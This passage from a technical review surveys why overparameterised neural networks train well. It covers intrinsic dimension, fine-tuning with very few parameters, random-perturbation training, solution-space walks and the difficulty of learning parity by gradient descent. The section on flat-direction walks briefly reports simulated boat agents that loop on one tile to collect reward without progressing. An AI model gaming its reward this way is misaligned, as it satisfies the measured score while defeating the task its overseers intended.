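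Safran and colleagues prove that at least one unit can be split in this way if the student has no more units than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most the number of teacher units. They couldn't prove that every bad minimum meets the condition on lengths, but all the minima they found in experiments with 6 to 100 units did, and splitting any unit at those minima would have worked.

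The theorem doesn't rule out new bad minima in a larger student. "Surplus" also has a different meaning here. Because the loss covers all possible inputs, the number of constraints is unlimited, and the extra unit is surplus only relative to what the target needs. Even the standard PL condition fails near most of the larger students' perfect fits. Training still becomes easier, so PL\* can't fully explain why extra parameters help.

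### When solutions exist but are hard to find

Zecchina and Perrupato describe a model in which one can follow the effect of a growing surplus. A network has N hidden units with fixed random weights, and training sets only the N output weights, each of which must be 1 or −1. The network has to fit P examples labelled by a single-unit teacher. As N increases with P fixed, the problem passes through three phases:

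| Number of weights | Settings that fit | Can algorithms find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Small | None | No |
| Intermediate | Isolated points and disconnected clusters | Conjectured to be hard; none of the tested algorithms succeeded |
| Large | A large connected cluster, along with many isolated points | Yes |

The intermediate phase can be narrow. According to the review, a single unit with weights of 1 or −1 can fit random labels up to about 0.833 examples per weight, but the conjectured limit for finding a fit efficiently is about 0.77. At these limits, fitting 1,000 labels would take about 1,200 weights for a solution to exist and about 1,300 for an efficient algorithm to find it. These figures are for very large systems.

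In these models, a network needs more surplus parameters to be trainable than to have a solution. Even in the phase where training is easy, isolated solutions greatly outnumber clustered ones, so adding parameters helps only because the rare clusters join up.

### Features that change during training

In the kernel regime, the hidden units compute almost the same features after training as at the random start. Training only changes how the network combines them. Whether a network trains in this regime depends on the scale of its starting weights as well as its width, as the a·b network shows. If training starts at a = 10 and b = 0 and takes small steps, it ends very close to a = 10 and b = 0.1, and K rises from 100 by only 0.02%. If it starts at a = b = 0.1, it ends at a = b = 1, and K rises from 0.02 to 2. Both runs fit the target, but a linear approximation around the start describes only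 the run from a = 10.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a network of 200 hidden units that learns from a teacher network with three. They multiply the learning network's output by a constant. When the constant is 30, tiny changes in the weights can change the output enough that the loss falls while the weights hardly move. Theorists call this lazy training. When the constant is 0.1, the weights grow a lot and cluster around the teacher's three directions, which is called feature learning, or rich training.

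Infinite width doesn't rule out feature learning. If the last layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, instead of 1/√m, the hidden features still change during training, even in the limit. Simon and colleagues therefore suggest that the kernel limit is the wrong one to study, and point out that it often overestimates how many examples a network needs. For example, when a target depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, feature-learning networks can strengthen their weights in those directions and provably learn from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

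Researchers disagree about whether fixed features miss the essential part of deep learning. Mikhail Belkin, a co-author of the PL\* analysis, told Communications of the ACM that kernels may already contain deep learning's most important features. He accepts that networks can compute some things kernels can't, but says this does not show that practical networks do so. Boaz Barak of Harvard replied that learning features from data is an important part of deep learning's success, so an explanation has to go beyond kernels. Andrea Montanari of Stanford suspects that success comes from a mixture of the two. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is nearly linear, which gives Montanari's view some support.

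The strongest guarantees that training succeeds therefore apply where features barely change. When features do change, K changes too, and the initial decay rates no longer determine whether training succeeds. Theorists have guarantees for particular feature-learning models, but for the student and teacher networks, Safran and colleagues describe the general case as largely an open question.

### Starting scale and residual connections

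A network with a large surplus of parameters can still fail to train. If all the parameters of the sevens-and-ones network start at zero, training changes only the final offset, just as when every hidden unit is off. Random starting values avoid this, but in a deep network their scale matters.

On average, a ReLU layer passes on about half of the squared size of its signal, because about half its units are off. If each layer has m units and the random weights between layers have variance 1/m, the squared size halves at every layer, and after 100 layers it is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. With variance 4/m, it grows by the same factor. With variance 2/m, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues use in their theorem, it stays about the same. The gradients shrink or grow in a similar way during backpropagation. The number of parameters and the surplus are the same in all three cases.

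Even so, engineers could not make networks ever deeper just by stacking layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that AlexNet had five convolutional layers in 2012 and its successors VGG and GoogLeNet had 19 and 22 layers. Networks with residual connections then reached at least 152. A residual connection adds a layer's input h to its output g(h), so the signal and the gradient can get past the layer even if g contributes very little.

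Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced residual networks in 2015, compared networks with and without residual connections on ImageNet. Without them, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one. Expressivity was not the problem, because the deeper network could have represented everything the shallower one did by letting its additional layers pass their input on unchanged. With residual connections, which added no parameters in this comparison, the deeper network did better. They doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the deeper network's higher error, because they had already normalised the signals in each layer to keep them at a steady scale.

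Residual connections also depend on how large each layer's contribution is. If each of 100 layers adds an independent change as large as its input, the squared size of the signal doubles at every layer. Simon and colleagues describe two remedies, which multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. With 1/√depth, the factor is 0.1, so the squared size grows by 1% per layer and ends at about 2.7 times its original value. The two choices lead to different solutions in practical networks, and it isn't yet clear which is more important to study.

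Theorists have not settled why the connections help. In another 2018 analysis, Simon Du and colleagues derived a bound on training time that grows exponentially with depth for plain networks but only polynomially for residual ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues dispute that this shows an exponential advantage, because their own bound for ReLU networks is polynomial in both cases. That bound, however, assumes enormous widths, and the 34-layer plain network was far narrower.

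## How many directions of the parameter space learning uses

The theorems about very wide networks require far more parameters than engineers use. Experiments can instead restrict training to fewer directions than the network has parameters. If a network with 78,601 parameters still learns its task when training can move it in only a few hundred directions, then learning doesn't require all 78,601 directions.

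### Training in a random slice

The standard procedure comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They write the parameters of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ is the full list of p parameters, and θ₀ is an ordinary random starting point. P is a matrix with p rows and k columns, where each column is a random direction in parameter space with length 1. Training keeps θ₀ and P fixed and adjusts only z, a list of k numbers that all start at zero.

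The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger k until the network reaches a chosen standard, and the first k that does so is the intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues usually set the standard at 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training achieves, because the number of directions needed for full accuracy varied widely.

They illustrate the idea with 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Substituting θ₀ + Pz gives ten equations in k unknowns, which ten random directions are almost certainly enough to satisfy and nine are not. For linear equations, the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent constraints, however many parameters there are. By the same count, fitting 50,000 labelled digits exactly would take at least 50,000 directions, but in practice a network reached the 90% standard on MNIST digits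 with about 750 directions.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits, pixels rearranged | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
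| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |

The intrinsic dimension depended little on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on digits, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation may be noise. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly every extra parameter adds one dimension to the set of solutions, and suggest that this may be why larger networks are easier to train.

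The same network, with the same p, needed 190,000 directions for random labels but only about 750 for the true ones. (For random labels, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images rather than on new images, where a network could only guess.) Memorising all 50,000 random labels took 3.8 directions per label, and smaller sets took more per label, whereas learning to recognise digits took far fewer than one per example. Getting 90% of random ten-way labels right takes at least 2.5 bits per label, or about 0.7 bits per direction here, which is close to the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in small transformers.

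Intrinsic dimension also depends on the architecture. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, but it raised a convolutional network's intrinsic dimension from 290 to 1,400 because it destroyed the local patterns that the network relies on.

These results show that not every task needs billions of directions, but they don't refute the argument about saddle points. With 750 directions, the coin-flip estimate still puts the chance of a minimum at only about 1 in 10²²⁶. The frozen parameters, though random, apparently make the few trained numbers more effective. When Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way, these usually needed more parameters than the large network needed directions to reach the same accuracy.

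### An exact version for student networks

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension without reference to training, as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional plane meets the set of perfect settings with probability one.

Intrinsic dimension depends on the overall shape of the solution set as well as its dimension. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost surely meets a given flat plane, so the plane's intrinsic dimension is 1. The surface of a ball is also two-dimensional, but a random line or even a random plane can miss it, so its intrinsic dimension is 3. Any set of solutions that fits inside a finite region has the maximum intrinsic dimension, p. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest more tolerant versions of the definition for practical use, and note that the 90% standard already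 provides some tolerance.

They also calculate the quantity for a student network that learns from a teacher with unlimited data. If the student has M hidden ReLU units, the teacher has R, and there are D inputs, then for D of at least 5 the intrinsic dimension lies between

R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M

The upper limit comes from making R of the student's units identical to the teacher's, which fixes D + 2 parameters for each, and setting the output weights of the remaining units to zero. All other parameters can take any value.

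A student the size of the sevens-and-ones network (without its final offset) has 100 units and 78,600 parameters. If its teacher has three units, the intrinsic dimension is between 2,446 and 2,455. If the teacher also has 100 units, the intrinsic dimension is at least 78,300, so almost every direction matters. Safran and Shamir's student networks, which often got stuck, were also no larger than their teachers. With a three-unit teacher, enlarging the student to 1,000 units raises the number of parameters to 786,000 but the intrinsic dimension only to about 3,350.

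This agrees well with the measurements on digits, which depended heavily on the target but little on size. However, the theorem proves only that the plane contains a perfect setting, and gradient descent might still fail to find it.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Researchers soon applied the same idea to pretrained language models, which have already gone through a long first stage of training on general text. Gan and Isola credit Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta in *Neural Thickets* (2026) with showing in 2020 that fine-tuning such a model often succeeds within a surprisingly small random subspace.

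Hu and colleagues put this work to practical use in 2021 with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model contains many large tables of weights. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a product AB to it, where A has r columns and B has r rows. With r = 1, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Engineers now use LoRA to teach models to reason as well as to adapt their style. *Tina* (2025) describes a family of reasoning models made by applying LoRA to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

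Even with r = 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains far fewer. For each table, the method keeps the few directions that the table amplifies most and trains a very short list of numbers that determines how to recombine those directions through fixed random matrices. Many tables can share one list. The result still has the form θ₀ + Pz, but θ₀ is now a pretrained model, and the directions in P come partly from that model's weights.

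One experiment used the method with reinforcement learning to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that has 7.6 billion parameters. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely. With just 13 numbers trained, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

How much of this came from training is unclear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its table of results lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. The gain could therefore be 15 points or less than four. Harder tests provide better evidence. The same table gives these average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K:

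| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to the thousands of training problems.

The result depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, and matching reinforcement learning took 100 to 1,000 times as many. They suggest that imitation requires a model to learn every detail of a solution, relevant or not. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information, but that information is relevant to the task.

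The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the model. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tentatively suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

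### Is high dimension unnecessary?

The 13 numbers only make a small adjustment to parameters that pretraining has already set, so we can't conclude from these results that the other 7.6 billion parameters are superfluous. Testing whether learning needs high dimension requires starting from random weights, as Li and colleagues did. They needed only 750 directions for classifying digits, but more than 500,000 for ImageNet, which is at least 40% of the parameters in that network.

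The effect of model size is also a reason to doubt that the remaining parameters are superfluous. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models reached 95% of the performance of full training with fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, than smaller ones did. The simplest explanation is that a better pretrained model has less left to learn. The models had already learned most of what they needed during pretraining in a high-dimensional space, although that doesn't show that pretraining needed every dimension. Testing this would require pretraining a language model from scratch in a restricted subspace.

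### Good settings close to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola measured how common good parameter settings are around a pretrained model. Intrinsic dimension doesn't capture this because, as Li and colleagues caution, their method estimates only the dimension of the solution set, not its volume.

Gan and Isola define solution density as

δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

where θ is the list of pretrained parameters and s is the model's score on some task. The noise ε adds an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The density δ(m) is thus the chance that a random change to the whole model improves its score by at least m. In these measurements σ was 0.005.

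Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density of random parameter changes that matched or exceeded the original score rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, none of 500 random changes did so in the smallest model, but 64% did in the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Most changes were specialised, improving some tasks while making others worse, and this specialisation also increased with size.

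Random noise in billions of directions can improve a pretrained model. Gan and Isola suggest that this works because only a few directions matter for a given task, and the model lies in a region so broad that moving in the others does little harm. As a rough illustration, suppose an improvement requires a move to the correct side in each of 12 directions. A random change does this with probability 1 in 4,096, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion, so several thousand guesses would usually be enough.

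### Random guessing as a training method

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. They make 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and randomly change the parameters of each copy independently. They then score each copy on 200 training examples and keep the best 50, which answer each new question by majority vote.

They compared this with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and with evolution strategies, which also use random changes but improve the model over many steps. All the methods used the same amount of training computation. The table shows accuracy on three of the tests, including Countdown and a set of programming problems, for models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

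| Method | GSM8K (Qwen2.5, 3 billion) | Countdown (Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion) | Programming (Olmo 3 base, 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8% | 64.8% | 29.1% |
| Original model with voting | 82.5% | 66.8% | 39.1% |
| PPO | 83.1% | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| GRPO | 83.2% | 68.5% | 58.5% |
| Evolution strategies | 85.8% | 71.0% | 61.8% |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 87.9% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
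| Random guessing with voting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 40.5% |

Random guessing did well on the first two tests and badly on the third, where it barely beat voting with the original model. It also had an advantage, since it used 50 models at test time while PPO and GRPO used one. When the other methods voted too, their scores on Countdown rose to about 79%, still below random guessing's 85%. Running 50 models at test time isn't essential, though. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its own group of 50 scored 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the group.

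Some of the improvement comes only from fixing the format of answers, since a strict checker marks a correct answer wrong if its format is wrong. Gan and Isola found that, for the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, format fixes accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the gain, or about three-fifths, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for the other 12.3. Format fixes also made up a large share of GRPO's gains. They did this breakdown for only one size of model, so it's unclear how much of the rise in density with size reflects better reasoning.

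The language-model results also can't separate the effect of dimension from that of pretraining. A 32-billion-parameter model has 64 times as many parameters as a 0.5-billion-parameter one, but it is also much better at these tasks before its weights are changed, and either difference could explain the higher density. Random guessing from untrained weights scored close to zero at every size, which is some evidence that size alone isn't enough. Measuring the density at successive stages of one model's pretraining would be a cleaner test.

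### One architecture with three kinds of neighbourhood

Gan and Isola ran a small experiment that held the dimension fixed. They trained a simple network to predict the next value in a sequence of numbers. The sequences included straight lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and square waves. They then made 1,000 random changes to the network's parameters and checked how well each changed network could continue a particular straight line.

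| Pretraining | Effect of random changes | Prediction of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | Bad before and after the changes |
| All the families | Many different continuations | Some changes give a much better fit |
| Straight lines only | Very little variety | Almost perfect before any change |

Without pretraining, good settings were too far away for random guessing to find. Larger random changes altered the predictions but produced no good continuations. After varied pretraining, many nearby settings specialised in different families, which Gan and Isola call a thicket. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already fit the target and had nothing to improve, so solution density, as they define it, was as low as without pretraining.

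All three networks have the same architecture and number of parameters. Pretraining made their surroundings in parameter space differ, so high dimension alone can't guarantee that good settings are nearby. This is direct evidence against the inference in Moulton's essay that good parameters are always a short jump away. But the experiment is small, and it doesn't show that dimension is irrelevant, because it never varies the number of parameters while keeping the quality of pretraining fixed. Gan and Isola say they don't know exactly when or why pretraining produces thickets in large models.

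### Walking along flat directions

If only a few directions matter for a task, the loss should be nearly flat along most of the others, and one might expect movement along them to change nothing important. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* by moving the parameters of trained networks along their flat directions.

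The method moves through parameter space while keeping a network's outputs close to the original ones. It measures how far the outputs have moved and computes the curvature of this quantity in different directions. It then takes a small step where the curvature is close to zero, followed by a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs. It recomputes the flat directions whenever the outputs start to drift. It can also steer towards particular networks, for example those whose hidden units behave as differently as possible.

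One of their networks had 64 hidden units and had to remember three bits. The original stored each of the eight possible memories as a stable pattern of activity, which stayed still until the next input. After an unsteered walk, the network still answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but the stable patterns had disappeared, and its activity kept moving within eight separate regions, one for each memory. Some of the steered networks performed equally well on the task but were worse at keeping a memory for longer than usual or after a disturbance.

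The same happened in an image classifier with 22 million parameters. A steered walk changed its weights by only 1.3% in total size and reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yet its internal representations of images ended up less similar to the original's than an untrained network's were, by the similarity measure Huang and colleagues used.

In these two cases, the walks changed the networks' internal workings but left their outputs almost the same. In reinforcement learning, where many behaviours can earn the same reward, the walks also changed behaviour. A simulated fly trained to find the source of a smell originally surged into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. After the walk, it followed the plume's edge instead and earned about the same reward. In another task, a simulated boat earned a reward for entering certain tiles in the clockwise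 direction. All ten trained networks went round the track as intended. After walks that preserved this reward, three of them moved on and off a single tile instead, which earned the reward without making progress.

Huang and colleagues also measured the share of flat directions in convolutional networks of different widths, trained to distinguish different numbers of image classes. The share rose with network width and fell with the number of classes. Even the narrowest network on the hardest task kept a large share of flat directions, but on harder tasks, moving along those directions changed the outputs more.

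## Targets that large networks fail to learn by gradient descent

Gradient descent usually fails to learn some rules that large networks can represent. One example is whether the number of black pixels in a 784-pixel image is odd. About 1,600 ReLU units are enough to compute this, which is a small network by current standards, but training usually fails even when the network has far more units than it needs.

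### Parity over a hidden set of bits

Write each input as d bits, each equal to 1 or −1, and pick a secret subset S of the d positions. The parity target for S is the product of the bits at those positions:

h(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S

A parity target labels an input of d bits, each 1 or −1, using a fixed subset of those bits. The label is −1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are −1, and 1 otherwise. There are 2ᵈ subsets, so there are as many parity targets as possible inputs. The network trains on random labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones.

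Suppose S contains positions 2, 5 and 9. Flipping bit 9 flips the label, so someone who knows every bit except bit 9 can't predict the label better than chance. The same is true for bits 2 and 5, so no single bit, and no group of bits that lacks one of these three, carries any information about the label.

Even a guess about S that gets two of the three positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss. The product of two different parity functions is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, because each shared bit appears twice and its square is 1. That product is 1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so the two functions agree exactly half the time. Functions whose product averages zero are called orthogonal.

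In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) trace the difficulty back to Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, which contributed to scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much a gradient can reveal about which parity function produced the labels. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, and let g(x) be the list of slopes of that output with respect to each parameter. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, its gradient for the target h is

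∇F = E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. The first term is the same for every target. Everything the gradient reveals about h is therefore in the second term, which measures how strongly h correlates with the slope for each parameter.

Orthogonal targets have to share this correlation. We can treat each function as a list of its values on all inputs, so that orthogonal functions are lists at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of one slope with all the targets add up to at most the average square of that slope. If H is the family of possible targets and |H| is the number of them, the average squared correlation is at most that square divided by |H|. Adding up over all parameters gives

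Var ≤ G² / |H|

Here Var is the variance of the gradient when the target varies over H and the parameters stay fixed, and G² is the average squared length of g(x).

With 30 bits, |H| is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/32,768. With a batch of B random examples, the sampling error in the gradient is about G/√B. The batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to make the error as small as the part that depends on the target.

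The bound applies to any architecture, so widening the network can help only by increasing G. If each slope keeps its size, G² grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a thousand times as many parameters make up for only ten more bits. The network would have to grow exponentially with d to keep up. If the output is instead a sum over m hidden units divided by √m, as in the theorems about very wide networks, G hardly changes with width.

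Gradient descent with exact arithmetic could in principle use even a tiny signal in the gradient, so an impossibility proof has to assume that gradients are slightly inaccurate. An earlier theorem by Shamir shows that the number of steps must then grow exponentially, but it allows an adversary to choose the errors. Abbe and Sandon proved a similar result for random noise, which can be exponentially small. They showed that gradient descent on a network of polynomial size does essentially no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

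Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network to compute the parity of a random subset of d input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, several times as many as it needs to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased, and around d = 30 it was no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients, not to local minima or saddle points. The geometric explanation does not cover this failure, because a landscape without those obstacles could still have uninformative gradients. A path down to the solution may exist, but the gradients at the start are almost the same whichever of a billion possible solutions is the right one.

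### Fitting a parity table without learning the rule

A network can still fit a finite set of parity labels despite this difficulty. Abbe and Sandon generated images of 13-by-13 grids, with each square black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 such images. It learned the training labels within 80 passes through the data but did no better than guessing on new images.

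Those 1,000 images contained more than enough information to find the rule. If we rewrite the bits and labels as 0 and 1, each example becomes a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown per square indicating whether that square belongs to S. Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time, solves these equations quickly and needs only slightly more examples than unknowns. For 30 bits, 40 random examples are enough about 99.9% of the time.

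So another algorithm can learn parity easily and from little data. Parity is also compositionally sparse, since it is a chain of two-input exclusive ors. It is hard for gradient descent because the subset is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the target is known to be the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) can solve the problem.

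### Parities of a few bits

If only a small number k of the d bits matter, there are far fewer candidates. With d = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 instead of about a billion. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training can learn these sparse parities. They tested inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four relevant bits, on 15 network configurations. These included networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and a single unit with a sine-wave activation.

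In every combination, stochastic gradient descent reached 100% accuracy on new inputs within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at the best of four step sizes. The number of steps grew roughly as d, the number of input bits, raised to a power proportional to k, the number of bits in the parity. If that power were exactly k, doubling d would multiply the steps needed to learn a four-bit parity by 16. The exponent was larger on larger problems.

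In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training is a random search that eventually hits the solution, even though it looks like one. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Training time also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples came up.

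They explain the success with a calculation for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. This unit is on when at least half of the bits are 1, so it computes a majority vote. The slope for a weight depends on how strongly this vote correlates with the product of the target and that weight's bit. Multiplying by a bit in S removes it from the parity, leaving k − 1 bits, while multiplying by any other bit adds it, giving k + 1. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the weights for bits in S get slightly larger slopes.

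The difference is about d^(−(k−1)/2), ignoring constants. For 30 bits and k = 4, that is about 1/160, and detecting it takes on the order of 27,000 examples. The variance bound gives about the same figure if H contains only the 27,405 four-bit parities. During the long plateau, the weights on the relevant bits gradually grow before accuracy noticeably improves. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues prove that nearly all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49%.

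On a problem with 40 bits, three of them relevant, widening the network shortened training time only up to a point, after which it levelled off. If training were a random search, each added unit would be another chance of success, so training time should have kept falling.

### Targets with a staircase

Two targets can depend on the same number of hidden bits and still differ greatly in difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare these two, where z₁ to z₄ are four unknown bits out of d:

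z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first target, a staircase, correlates with only one individual bit, z₁, so the gradient identifies z₁ at the start. Once the network has units that depend on z₁, training can use the term z₁z₂ to find z₂, and then the longer terms to find z₃ and z₄. The second target is a four-bit parity with no shorter terms, so training has to find all four bits at once.

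They measure the difference by a number called the leap. Put the terms of the target in an order and count how many new bits each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes it as small as possible. With a fresh example at every step, training should take on the order of d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about d steps for a leap of 1. For 100 bits, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

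| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding one intermediate term to the parity thus makes training about 10,000 times faster, although the rule has become longer.

The general formula is a conjecture, and it allows for rare exceptions in which the coefficients cancel. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a simplified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 bits and 300 hidden units, they used a target whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each larger group of bits. These plateaus are saddle points, and how long training stays at one depends on how many bits the network has to learn together.

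Networks can learn a staircase one step at a time only if their features change during training. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) summarises earlier work showing that networks can learn a staircase on k hidden bits from about d examples, where d is the total number of input bits, whereas linear methods with fixed features need about dᵏ. With 100 input bits and k = 4, that is about a hundred examples versus a hundred million. The kernel regime, in which features stay fixed, therefore doesn't explain how networks learn these targets so quickly.

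### Supplying the intermediate steps

If a target has no staircase, labelling the intermediate results can sometimes provide one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with pictures that each showed a straight line sloping up or down. The network received one or more pictures at once and had to predict whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. Trained only on the final answer, it succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the training data also included the slope in each picture, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps.

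Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for transformers in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They compute the parity of k hidden bits with a binary tree that multiplies two values at a time. For 16 relevant bits out of 30, this takes 15 multiplications. If only the final answer is labeled, training has to distinguish about 145 million possible subsets. Labeling the result of every multiplication splits the task into 15 small problems, each with at most 946 possible pairs.

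If training supplies the correct intermediate results at each step, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. If it must use its own intermediate results, the number of training steps still grows only logarithmically, provided that it can check those results against additional data. When about a constant share of the bits is relevant and only the final answer is labelled, any method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients of the average loss provably fails to learn the parity in a polynomial number of steps.

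The transformer in these proofs is heavily simplified. Kim and Suzuki build in a function that multiplies two bits, and the attention layer selects which earlier positions to read without using their content. Training only has to find which two positions to read for each multiplication.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions or studies other ways of training:

- *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that transformers trained on written-out steps need exponentially fewer examples of parity than those trained without them. Its analysis assumes that each step depends on exactly one earlier symbol.
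- *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends the positive results to reinforcement learning.
- *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning guarantee for the parity of all input bits when the transformer writes out its steps, and a much weaker one when it doesn't.
- *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers a transformer that learns, in stages, to carry out the steps inside its layers. It needs log₂k layers, so eight are enough for 256 relevant bits.

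This is consistent with the variance bound, because the intermediate labels contain information about S that gradient descent can't extract from the final answers. Whoever writes these labels must already know the steps. Rewarding correct final answers is not a substitute for the labels. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of small parities on which imitation followed by standard reinforcement learning fails, because the model earns a reward only if it gets the entire chain right by luck, and the chance of that is exponentially small. Revealing part of the solution makes the remaining step easy enough to learn.

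### Networks built to run another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon also proved that deep learning is, in one sense, universal, which is the best reply to these failures. If some algorithm can learn a family of rules in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent can learn the same family with almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps, given the right network of polynomial size and the right starting weights. These weights don't depend on which rule in the family produced the labels. Parity is such a family, so gradient descent can learn it with the right network and starting weights.

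In the proof, the network runs the other algorithm. Some of its weights serve as memory, and other parts form circuits that read this memory, compute the next step and arrange for the following gradient update to change particular weights by the intended amounts. The designer has to keep gradient updates from changing the circuits themselves. An example the network already predicts correctly causes no update, so the construction uses random bits to keep the memory working. For parity, the network could in effect collect equations and carry out Gaussian elimination.

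This works with one example per update but fails with large batches. The gradient from a single example can record that example in full, whereas averaging many gradients mixes the information from their examples. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which applies to gradients averaged over large batches.

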